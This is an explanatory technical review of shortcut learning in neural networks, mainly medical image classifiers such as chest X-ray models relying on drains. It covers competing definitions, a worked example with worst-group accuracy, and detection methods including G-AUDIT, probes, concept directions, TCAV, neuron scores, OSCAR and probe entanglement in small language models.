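# Detecting shortcut learning and proxy features in trained neural networks: methods and validation

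## What a shortcut is and what it means to detect one

Shortcut learning happens when a neural network learns to give right answers by relying on something that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data. Chest X-rays are a well-studied example. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (a pneumothorax) by putting a drain into the chest, so drains and collapsed lungs tend to appear together in a hospital's archive. A network trained to identify collapsed lungs can do well by looking for the drain, which has a crisp outline, and ignoring the faint edge of the lung. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network that scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The score is AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one,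 so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network therefore did worse on images without drains, although patients without drains are the ones it ought to help, because a patient with a drain already has a diagnosis.

Researchers often compare such networks to Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to small involuntary movements of the questioner. The horse got 50 of 56 answers right when it could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when it could not.

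Newer and larger models take shortcuts too. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes an image-and-text model that classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of the concepts it relied on most was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and ECG leads. In MedCLIP, a medical image-and-text model, Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap than the earlier network's, 0.840 with drains against 0.812 without. However, the drain labels were unreliable, since three of the five images they inspected were labelled "no drain" but showed one. Other documented cues include the scanner's manufacturer, ink marks on skin and the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) adds that networks exploit cues people cannot see.

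### What goes on inside a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (for the first layer, the pixels), combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers that an inner layer computes for an input are called activations. Together they form a vector, also called an embedding, which is a point in a space of perhaps a thousand dimensions. Inputs that the network handles similarly tend to lie near one another in that space. The last layer turns the final embedding into a score for each label.

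An attribution is a score for how much each part of the input, or each internal feature, contributed to one prediction. For an image, it is usually a heatmap. The calculation depends on assumptions, so a bright patch over the lung is evidence about what the network used, not a direct measurement of it.

### Definitions, and why there are several

A core feature is one that the people who set the task intend the model to use, such as the shape of a lesion. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the data but is irrelevant to the intended task. A proxy feature is one that a model uses in place of the intended feature because the two occurred together in training. A shortcut is the model's reliance on a spurious feature. The chest drain is a spurious feature of the archive whether or not a network uses it, and it becomes a proxy feature once a network uses it to diagnose.

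*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) defines shortcuts formally. A task maps a set of input features to a set of target features, and some of the inputs, $F_{\text{relevant}}$, are relevant to solving the task in the intended way. The correlation between two features, $c(f_i, f_j)$, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly they go together. It is spurious if $f_j$ is a target and $f_i$ is an input outside $F_{\text{relevant}}$. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The definition does not depend on the correlation's strength, so a feature that matches the label every time can still be spurious. An earlier survey, *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), instead requires a spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the label.

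They also distinguish two origins of correlations. A correlation is world-induced if it holds in reality, as with waterbirds and water, or drains and collapsed lungs. It is sampling-induced if it results from how the data was collected, as when one photographer, who signs the pictures, took every waterbird photograph in a collection. Collecting a dataset with better sampling removes only the sampling-induced kind.

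A rival definition avoids the word "relevant" altogether. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, split the input $z$ into two parts and compare the training data with the data the model will meet in use. The part $z_{\text{spurious}}$ earns its name if

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{in deployment.}$$

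In words, once the core feature is known, the spurious feature still carries information about the label $y$ in the training data but not in deployment.

The two definitions classify the chest drain differently. Drains will also accompany collapsed lungs at other hospitals, so a drain may well still provide information that the visible lung does not. In that case the drain is not spurious by the conditional-independence test, but it is spurious by Steinmann's definition, because the model is not meant to diagnose a collapsed lung from a drain. The definitions also give different results when the core feature fully determines the label in the training data. No other feature can then add information about the label, so the test of Tanaka and colleagues finds no spurious feature, even though a network could still ignore the core feature and use the other one.

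Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, write that the field "still lacks a unified, formal definition". They identify three traditions, which define a shortcut as a feature that fails when the data shift, a feature with no causal link to the label, or a feature that tiny adversarial changes can break. They instead compare two features on pairs of inputs where the features conflict, and call one a shortcut relative to the other if the model's mistakes follow it more closely. This definition is broad. They prove that if a core feature exists, any model whose accuracy is strictly between 0 and 100% has some shortcut relative to it. Having a shortcut is then nearly the same as making mistakes, so the definition does little to help someone find a particular shortcut. Steinmann's definition seems more useful for detection because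 it treats the correlation as a property of the data and the shortcut as a property of a model.

### Why training produces shortcuts

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce error on labelled examples, but the labels don't specify which features should determine the answer. The network can therefore fit the training data using a rule its designers didn't intend. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) illustrates this with pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could classify these pictures correctly by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. A simple three-layer network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters varied where the objects appeared.

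A loosely specified task makes shortcuts possible, and networks often choose them largely because some features are easier to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). The paper uses artificial datasets with two hidden features. The core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time. The other did so less often, 85% of the time in one series, but was made up to 64 times larger in the input. Networks relied on the larger feature more than the best possible classifier would, and sometimes preferred it to the core feature. Linear models were close to unbiased, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce the bias, and extra depth increased it. In a version with images, making one coloured shape larger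 than the other was enough to produce the bias. This may partly explain why networks so often rely on backgrounds, which fill most of a photograph, rather than on the objects in front of them.

*Sometimes less is more* (2026) points out that predictivity has a simple formula, while availability has several competing ones, such as the minimum number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs, or how well a linear probe can decode the feature before training starts. Availability can have an extreme effect on which feature a network uses. In a 2020 experiment described in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), each image joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to give the label. Every network relied entirely on the digit, so swapping the photograph did not change its predictions. Larger networks and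 ensembles did no better.

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) found in *Freeze then Train* that networks learn core features well only when those features are less noisy than the spurious ones. Medical images often don't meet this condition, because a tube is clearly present or absent, while early disease is a matter of degree. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that devices are often easier to identify than the illness and can influence predictions more.

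Does more data help? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A rule costs $L$ bits to describe, plus $D$ wasted bits for every training example it predicts imperfectly, and the network behaves as if it picked the rule with the lowest total $L + N \cdot D$ over $N$ examples. It follows that a simple shortcut beats the core rule as long as

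$$N < \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{core}}}.$$

If the core rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut and saves a quarter of a bit per image, the network should switch from the shortcut to the core rule at 20,000 images. In a test on coloured digits, with colour as the easy shortcut, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The images also carried small watermarks that were hard to memorise but highly predictive. With enough data, networks stopped using the digit's shape and used the watermarks instead, so more data rules out simple shortcuts but can eventually lead networks to adopt more complex ones.

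The training procedure also has some influence. In Li and colleagues' analysis, computing each update from the whole dataset favours the shortcut, while computing it from small random batches favours the core feature.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 images, 1,000 with a disease and 1,000 without. A small marker appears on 950 of the diseased images and 50 of the healthy ones. The label and the marker together divide the images into four groups. Two of these, diseased images without the marker and healthy images with it, are called conflicting groups because the marker suggests the wrong label. The table compares a model that uses only the marker with a model that uses the lesion and is right 90% of the time, whether or not the marker is present.

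| | Images | Reads only the marker | Reads the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, marker | 950 | 100% | 90% |
| Diseased, no marker (conflicting) | 50 | 0% | 90% |
| Healthy, marker (conflicting) | 50 | 0% | 90% |
| Healthy, no marker | 950 | 100% | 90% |
| Average over all images | 2,000 | 95% | 90% |
| New site, marker on half of each class | | 50% | 90% |

The marker reader has the higher average accuracy, but it is worthless at the new site. Worst-group accuracy, which *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) defines as the minimum of the accuracies across groups, is 0% for the marker reader and 90% for the other model, so choosing by this measure reverses the decision. Group DRO, the method of *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), applies the same idea to training by minimising the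 loss of whichever group is doing worst.

The marker reader is not malfunctioning, because the marker is stronger evidence of disease in these 2,000 images than the lesion reading is. The marker is 19 times as common on diseased images as on healthy ones, while a positive lesion reading, at 90% accuracy, is only 9 times as common. If the two kinds of evidence err independently, the most accurate rule for these images follows the marker whenever the two disagree, so reading the lesion as well would not improve average accuracy.

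Worst-group accuracy can detect a shortcut only if somebody already suspects the marker and has labelled it. The conflicting groups are small, and with 50 images a true accuracy of 90% could easily be measured as 84% or 96%. A group can also be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to the marker. Undrained lung collapses may be smaller, for example, so some of the gap between 0.940 and 0.770 could reflect that difficulty rather than reliance on drains.

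### Four claims that detection can mean

A finding that "the model has a marker shortcut" can bundle together four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the feature is in the data and correlates with the label. Counting images is enough to establish this. Here, 95% of diseased images and 5% of healthy ones carry the marker. Geirhos and colleagues call this a shortcut opportunity. A network trained on these images might still use the lesion instead of the marker.

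A further claim is that the model encodes the feature. The usual evidence comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained to read an attribute from a model's activations. If the probe can tell from the embedding alone whether an image had a marker, the embedding contains that information. This does not show that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on the inner workings of networks, notes that a representation can hold leftover information that later computation never uses. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites evidence of this from a 2021 result in which probes scored highly on properties that the model did not need for its task. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent, since the probe may be too simple to read it.

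To say that the model uses the feature is to make a causal claim, that the prediction would have been different if the marker had been absent and everything else had stayed the same. One way to test this, called amnesic probing, is to delete from the activations whatever the probe found and see whether behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises the finding from this work that a probe's performance need not track how much the information matters to the task. A model can also rely on a feature to a greater or lesser degree. Where the spurious and core features correlate, even an ideal classifier puts some weight on the spurious one, so Hermann and colleagues measure shortcut bias as the model's reliance minus the optimal classifier's reliance. By this measure, a model can use the marker and have a bias of zero.

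In practice, the most important claim is usually that the model's use of the marker causes errors. A model can use the marker and still classify 1,900 of 2,000 images correctly. To attribute a particular mistake to the marker, an investigator has to show that removing the marker corrects the mistake. Scores may also fail to reveal a shortcut. *Mask of Truth* reports experiments that hid parts of medical images from networks. The scores gave strong evidence of shortcuts for chest X-rays but none for glaucoma, an eye disease. Attributions could also miss shortcuts in the eye images, because a network can use the wrong feature within the correct region.

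If the marker causes errors, the model must be using it, and if the model uses the marker, it must encode it in some form. But a model can encode the marker without using it, and can use it without making errors as a result. A good deal of the overclaiming in this field comes from assuming otherwise.

### Classifiers that agree on everything

If we remove the 100 conflicting images from the example, every diseased image has a marker and no healthy image does. A lesion reader that makes no errors then returns the same label as the marker reader for all 1,900 remaining images. Two classifiers $C_1$ and $C_2$ are behaviourally identical relative to a distribution of inputs if $C_1(x) = C_2(x)$ for every $x$ drawn from it. Accuracy depends only on the labels a classifier returns, so the lesion reader and the marker reader will have the same accuracy on any test set from this distribution, however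 many images we collect from the same hospital.

People who test a trained model on held-out data are ordinarily in this position, because the held-out data has the same correlations as the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents the consequence in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and genomics, where one training procedure can produce many models that have equally strong held-out scores but behave very differently in use. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, conclude that one needs further assumptions to use accuracy on familiar data to choose the model that will do best on unfamiliar data.

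An investigator needs evidence other than the score to tell the classifiers apart. One option is to make inputs on which they would differ, for example by painting out the marker, or to find such inputs at another hospital. If neither is possible, the investigator can examine the network's internal features. This is hard because people usually work out what a feature stands for by looking at the images that activate it most, and here every one of those images would contain both a marker and a lesion.

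### Who decides what is spurious

Even if an investigator knows for certain that the model uses the marker, the data cannot establish that this is a shortcut, because that depends on the intended task. Steinmann and colleagues give the example of a bird in front of a lake. If the task is to identify the kind of bird from its body, the lake is spurious, but if the task is to classify by habitat, the lake is relevant and the body is spurious. The images and labels could be identical in both cases. Geirhos and colleagues likewise say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

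Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined how researchers make this judgment. Of 287 papers, 126 used failure to generalise as a criterion, 104 used irrelevance to the task, 80 used harmfulness and 53 used whether a person would rely on the correlation (a paper could count more than once). Only 12 used causality, which is the basis of the statistical definition of a spurious correlation. These criteria can conflict. For example, a texture too faint for any radiologist to see may still be predictive at every hospital, so it would be spurious by the standard of human use but not by that of generalisation.

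Occasionally mathematics can prove that a feature is irrelevant, without expert judgment. Tanaka and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, not their sizes, so stretching the values without reordering them cannot change which algorithm does better. But it changed the model's predictions enough that $R^2$, the share of variation explained, fell from 0.85 to 0.23.

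Nobody has a proof like that for chest X-rays. The drain is a shortcut if the model is meant to find collapsed lungs that doctors have missed. But if the model is meant to count how many patients in an archive had a collapsed lung, the drain is good evidence, and ignoring it would make the model worse.

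## Auditing training data and probing for named attributes

An investigator who suspects certain attributes of being shortcuts, such as a patient's age, the scanner, a ruler in the photograph or the length of a text, can check them one at a time. Some checks compare the attribute with the labels in the training data and need no trained model. Others look for the attribute in a model's activations or attributions. All of these checks require someone to have named the attribute and recorded it for each input.

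### Auditing a dataset before training

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduced G-AUDIT, a procedure from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration for ranking attributes by the risk that a network will use them as shortcuts. The study was first released as a preprint, and ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported its publication in July 2026. G-AUDIT takes a dataset of inputs $X$ with labels $Y$ and attributes $A$, and gives each attribute two scores.

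The utility of an attribute is the amount of information it carries about the label:

$$\text{utility} = I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A).$$

$H(Y)$ is the entropy of the label, or its uncertainty in bits, and $H(Y \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the earlier worked example, a marker appeared on 950 of 1,000 diseased images and 50 of 1,000 healthy ones. The two classes are the same size, so the label's entropy is 1 bit. Knowing whether the marker is present reduces the uncertainty to 0.29 bits, so the marker's utility is 0.71. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust the score for chance, because an attribute with many categories will seem to carry some information about almost any label.

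An attribute that has utility can become a shortcut only if it also leaves a trace in the image, because the network receives the image and not the patient's file. Detectability measures that trace. The investigators divide the dataset into parts, train a "surrogate" network on all parts but one to predict the attribute from the input, and use it to predict the attribute for the remaining part. They repeat this until every input has a prediction $\hat{A}$. Detectability is $I(A;\hat{A})$, the mutual information between the true attribute and the predictions.

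If the marker usually accompanies the disease, a surrogate can take a shortcut and predict the marker by recognising the disease. G-AUDIT therefore trains one surrogate on the diseased images and another on the healthy ones, so that recognising the disease no longer helps. This correction is right when the label causes the input, as a disease causes its appearance on an X-ray. When the input influences the label, splitting by label creates associations that weren't there. Suppose the label is death, and both wounds and disease can cause it. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had a disease, even if wounds and disease are unrelated in the population. In such cases G-AUDIT trains a single surrogate on all the data.

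The investigators then plot every attribute by its two scores and look first at those that are high on both. They set no threshold for flagging an attribute because the scores are not easily comparable between datasets. The two axes resemble Hermann and colleagues' predictivity and availability, but detectability measures how well a network can learn an attribute when trained to do so, which may differ from how readily it picks up the attribute while learning something else.

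An optional calibration step uses an attribute's utility to estimate how much performance a model could lose. The investigators add an artificial watermark that matches the label, then flip its value on randomly chosen images until its utility equals that of the real attribute. They train a model on these images and test it on others where the watermark always indicates the wrong label. The drop in AUROC approximates the worst case, because the test assumes that the attribute is perfectly visible and that its correlation with the label reverses completely.

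### What the audits found

Drenkow and colleagues applied the procedure to ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin photographs, with the task of separating malignant from benign lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
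| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest attributes describe the image file, not the patient, and probably stand in for the camera or the clinic. Since the investigators resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, the surrogate must have detected traces left by the original format. Age was nearly as informative about malignancy, but the surrogate could barely detect it in the images. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but carried no information about the label.

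In the calibration, an attribute with a utility of only 0.05 lowered the model's AUROC by about 0.2 in the worst case. In a dataset with equal numbers of diseased and healthy images, a marker has this utility if it appears on about 63% of the diseased images and 37% of the healthy ones.

The audit of clinical notes concerned models that judge whether a physician's wording stigmatises a patient, as "claims" can in "the patient claims to brush their teeth". The data were 5,201 labelled passages on three themes. For two themes, compliance and appearance, the medical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But every obstetrics and gynaecology patient in these records was female, and about 95% of paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relies on specialty may still treat patients differently by race or sex.

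In 34,386 intensive-care records used to predict death, many of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements, such as a missing temperature, which appeared in the data as a negative placeholder. Ventilation and drugs such as norepinephrine were also highly detectable, and some attributes could lower AUROC by about 0.2 in the worst case. Doctors give norepinephrine to patients whose blood pressure is dangerously low, so, like a chest drain, it can be a shortcut or good evidence depending on the task. Drenkow and colleagues leave experts to judge which it is, because a legitimate core feature will also score highly on both axes.

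The audit also scores each attribute separately, so it can miss a pair that predicts the label only in combination. It can score only recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues write that it would have detected chest drains and X-ray watermarks automatically, but that is true only if the archive lists them. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes ISIC 2019 as well known for rulers and ink marks beside malignant lesions and colourful band-aids beside benign ones, but the skin audit by Drenkow and colleagues included none of these attributes.

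### Training a probe, and what it can establish

A dataset audit can show that a shortcut is possible. To test whether a particular model encodes the attribute behind that shortcut, an investigator can freeze the model's weights, record its activations at one layer on a set of inputs, and train a probe (usually a linear classifier) to predict the attribute from those activations. The investigator then scores the probe on new inputs.

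Probes can detect many attributes, including some that are of little use to the model. In the skin data, a probe on the diagnostic model recovered the patient's sex with an F1 score of 0.768 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). But sex had a utility of only 0.003, so a model would gain almost nothing by diagnosing from sex alone.

A more direct test comes from *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, which introduced a method called OSCAR. The researchers trained models to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and varied how strongly the diagnosis correlated with the patient's sex. The most biased training set had 25 images in each of the two groups that went against the correlation and 4,975 in each of the other two, while the balanced set had 2,500 in all four. A probe for sex scored an AUROC of 0.924 on the most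 biased model and 0.909 on the balanced one, although the biased model did far worse on its worst group. The result was similar for photographs of faces, where the task was hair colour and the correlated attribute was gender, with probe scores of 0.982 on the most biased model and 0.972 on the balanced one. With a different network, the X-ray probe score fell from 0.877 on the most biased model to 0.758 on the balanced one. Probe scores can therefore reflect bias in the training data, but they are a poor guide to whether a model has the shortcut.

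A probe can also score well on a marker that the model doesn't encode. The lesion reader from the worked example ignores the marker and is right about the lesion 90% of the time. Diseased images usually have the marker, so a probe can predict "marker" whenever the model detects a lesion and be right on 1,720 of the 2,000 images, or 86%. An investigator can rule this out by probing the diseased and healthy images separately, as G-AUDIT does with its surrogates, or by choosing probe images in which the marker and the disease are unrelated.

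### Concept directions and bias scores

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The list of weights is itself a vector in activation space, and it points towards inputs that have the attribute. Researchers call it a concept direction or concept activation vector. Given such a direction $\mathbf{h}$ at some layer, every input $x$ gets a bias score

$$s_{\text{bias}}(x) = \mathbf{h}^{\top}\mathbf{a}(x),$$

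which is the dot product of the direction with the activations $\mathbf{a}(x)$. For instance, if a layer had only two neurons and $\mathbf{h}$ were $(0.6, 0.8)$, an image with activations $(5, 1)$ would score 3.8 and one with activations $(1, 5)$ would score 4.6. The second image would be the more likely of the two to contain the attribute.

The direction that best detects an attribute can differ from the direction in which the attribute moves the activations. Suppose one neuron responds to both a marker and the image's brightness, while another responds only to brightness. A good classifier subtracts the second neuron's activation from the first's to cancel the brightness, so its direction is $(1, -1)$. Adding a marker changes only the first neuron, so the marker's direction is $(1, 0)$. Pahde and colleagues therefore use a standard linear classifier to find images with an artefact. To represent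 the artefact's effect, for example when removing it from a model, they recommend a direction calculated from the covariance between the activations and the attribute.

They use the bias score to reduce labelling work. An investigator starts with a few images known to contain the artefact, perhaps from one of the clustering methods in the next section, and fits a direction. The program then ranks the images without an artefact label by bias score. A person inspects the top of the list and corrects the labels, the program refits the direction, and the cycle repeats until the labels stop changing.

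Pahde and colleagues studied four medical datasets of skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The table shows their retrieval scores for six artefacts, some natural and some planted, in the three image datasets. The scores are average precision, which is close to 1 only if nearly all the top-ranked images contain the artefact. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information across them. The ResNet50 scores come from the third of its four blocks of layers, and the transformer's from its last layer.

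| Artefact | ResNet50, direction | ResNet50, best single neuron | Vision transformer, direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid (skin) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Ruler (skin) | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Planted black circle (skin) | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Planted timestamp (digestive tract) | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Pacemaker (chest) | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Planted brightness (chest) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

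Directions usually did better than single neurons, but in ResNet50's last block, one neuron detected pacemakers with an average precision of 0.95, against 0.77 for the direction. Whether the method works can depend on the layer. In VGG16, an older convolutional network, average precision for pacemakers rose from 0.16 at the fourth convolutional layer to 0.87 at the tenth. When an artefact is rare, AUROC can be high even if precision is poor. For the timestamp, the last convolutional layer of VGG16 had an AUROC of 0.98 but an average precision of only 0.43.

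Some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the labels. Pahde and colleagues show examples from the top-scoring 1% of images not labeled as containing a ruler or a pacemaker, and these examples do contain one. Retrieval may therefore work somewhat better than the table suggests. The table's scores come from directions fitted to existing labels, so they measure how well the ranking works, not how much each round of human correction improves it.

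A direction can also represent something slightly different from the attribute it is named after. An investigator can check this by computing a heatmap of the pixels that raise the bias score, rather than the diagnosis score. For the planted black circle, the heatmaps highlighted only the rim, although the artefact covered a much larger area.

### From encoding towards use

A high bias score means that an image probably contains the artefact, but doesn't show whether the artefact affected the diagnosis. The TCAV score is a common way to get better evidence of that influence. It is the share of inputs containing the artefact for which a small step along $\mathbf{h}$ would raise the model's score for a given class. A TCAV score of 0.5 is taken to mean no influence, because steps along $\mathbf{h}$ then raise the class score as often as they lower it.

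A TCAV score near the neutral value of 0.5 is weak evidence that a model ignores an attribute, as electrocardiogram experiments by Pahde and colleagues show. They planted a burst of constant signal in half the training recordings of one heart condition. The trained model then gave false alarms for that condition on 43% of the test recordings with the burst, compared with almost none on clean recordings. The model clearly used the burst, but its TCAV score was only 0.06 from neutral. When they suppressed the direction representing the burst inside the model, false alarms fell to 2%, yet the TCAV score moved further from neutral, to a distance of 0.10.

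Directions for correlated concepts can also overlap. A direction for skin tone, for example, may contain some of the colour patterns that doctors use to recognise melanoma. Pahde and colleagues found that suppressing VGG16's direction for the planted black circle, regardless of the input image, reduced accuracy on clean images from 0.85 to 0.42. Suppressing it only under certain conditions, such as when an image seemed to contain the artefact, left accuracy at 0.84. The direction evidently carried information that the model needed for ordinary diagnosis. So even if a bias score correlates with a model's mistakes, the named artefact may not be the cause, because the score may also reflect features correlated with it.

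### Scoring individual neurons

If a network kept its shortcut in a few dedicated neurons, an investigator could simply look for them. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, tested this idea with a "neuron spurious score". It requires a mask $m_j$ for each image $j$ that outlines the spurious region, such as the coloured calibration patch in some skin photographs. For each neuron $i$ in the layer before the output, they compute a heatmap of the image regions that drive it, and keep only the bright part, $b_{ij}$. The score is the share of the bright part that falls inside the mask, averaged over $N$ images:

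$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\sum b_{ij}\odot m_j}{\sum b_{ij}}.$$

In ResNet18, a small convolutional network, scores on the skin images ranged from 0 to 0.8. High-scoring neurons consistently responded to the patch and low-scoring ones to the lesion, while those in between responded to the patch in some images and the lesion in others. But disconnecting every neuron that scored above 0.7 raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%. Most of the shortcut therefore remained, presumably in the mixed neurons and in how the output layer combined them.

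Another experiment by Le and colleagues supports this. They left all the neurons unchanged and retrained only the output layer, on data with groups of equal size. The network then relied on the patch much less, although it still encoded it about as much as before. Worst-group accuracy rose to 71%, while the average spurious score of the neurons still in use fell only from 0.40 to 0.39.

The search found no clear set of spurious neurons in vision transformers. The transformer's average score on the skin images was 0.23, against 0.40 for ResNet18, but its shortcut was worse, with a worst-group accuracy of 16%. The low score may be partly because heatmaps were more spread out for transformers, and a diffuse heatmap overlaps little with a small mask whatever the neuron encodes. A low score therefore does not show that a vision transformer is free of shortcuts.

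### Comparing where models look

OSCAR compares attributions rather than activations. It tests whether a model's attributions fall on the same image regions as those of a model trained to recognise the suspected attribute. It requires three models. The test model is the one under audit. The attribute model is trained to predict the attribute, such as the patient's sex, from the same kind of image. The baseline model is trained on the original task with data in which the attribute and the label are unrelated.

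For each model, the program computes a heatmap for every test image, divides it into regions and ranks the regions by their average importance. Taking the median rank of each region across all images gives one profile per model. The test and attribute profiles might agree simply because the middle of an X-ray is informative for any task. OSCAR therefore uses regression to remove from both profiles whatever the baseline profile can predict, and correlates what is left:

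$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}(e_{\text{test}},\, e_{\text{attribute}}).$$

For the most biased models, this partial correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97 on faces, between 0.76 and 0.92 on chest X-rays, and 0.89 on brain scans. As the researchers added conflicting examples to the training data, the partial correlation fell towards zero on the X-rays and became negative on the faces. It tracked the strength of the shortcut much better than the probe did on the same models. The plain correlation between the test and attribute profiles hardly changed on the X-rays, so the baseline model is essential to the method.

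The baseline also requires enough labelled data to balance the groups. Anyone with such data can detect a problem just by measuring worst-group accuracy. OSCAR adds a map of the regions responsible. To test the maps on faces, the researchers reduced the influence of regions associated with gender and strengthened those associated with the task. Worst-group accuracy in ResNet50 rose from 21% to 75%, while shuffled versions of the map left it at 21% on average. On chest X-rays, the same treatment raised it only from 26% to 30% in one network and slightly lowered it in another. The researchers suggest that a single map for all patients is less useful here because fluid around the lungs has no fixed location.

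Two models can also use different features of the same region. A hair-colour classifier and a gender classifier may both rely on the hair, one on its colour and the other on its length. The method can narrow down where a shortcut might be, but a high correlation doesn't prove that the models share a feature.

### Angles between probes in language models

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, a student workshop paper at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, proposes a cheaper way to separate harmful encoding from harmless encoding. It fits one probe for the task and another for the shortcut at every layer, and measures how closely their directions $\mathbf{w}_c$ and $\mathbf{w}_s$ align:

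$$\text{entanglement} = \left|\cos(\mathbf{w}_c, \mathbf{w}_s)\right|.$$

A value of 0 means the directions are at right angles, and 1 means they lie along the same line. The idea is that a model can store a shortcut without harm as long as the shortcut's direction is separate from the one the model uses for the task.

Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to tell positive from negative film reviews. In one version of the data, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive reviews began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". When 99% of training examples contained the capitalization shortcut, Llama's accuracy on ordinary text fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, and Gemma's from 91.8% to 60.2%. The speaker labels reduced accuracy less, with Gemma still at 84.2%, even though the probe could detect them perfectly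 or almost perfectly. Entanglement was high for capitals and low for speaker labels, as the idea predicts.

A third shortcut, word overlap, fits Singh's account less well. Models judging whether one sentence follows from another learned to rely on how many words the two shared. Singh presents this as harmful entanglement and the speaker labels as the harmless control, but in the comparison of training methods, the gap between accuracy with and without the shortcut was almost the same for both: 15.0 points for overlap and 14.0 for speaker labels in Llama, and 13.0 and 11.5 in Gemma.

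Singh also added a penalty on entanglement during training. It improved accuracy without the shortcut by exactly 10.0 points in all four combinations of model and shortcut where entanglement was supposed to be high, and made almost no difference for the speaker labels. Such uniform gains are surprising and need replication. The main results use a single random seed, and the plots meant to show that other seeds agree are labelled "illustrative". The probes for the film reviews were also trained on only 100 examples, while the activations have more than a thousand dimensions. Many different directions can separate so few points, so the measured angle is uncertain. The speaker labels are a good example of information that is easy to decode and does limited harm, but there is still little evidence that the angle can predict harm.

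### Searching without a list

All the methods described so far miss a shortcut that isn't on their list of candidates. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (Müller et al., 2023) describes a way to find candidates from the data. A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses each input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Its training encourages each number to control a separate aspect of the input. The researchers look for numbers that predict the label, and a person then varies one of them to see what changes in the reconstruction. If the image gains or loses a border, for example, the border is a candidate shortcut. Like G-AUDIT, this method examines the dataset rather than a particular classifier, so it can show that a shortcut is available but not that a classifier uses it. It may also miss small markers, because autoencoders tend to blur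 fine detail.

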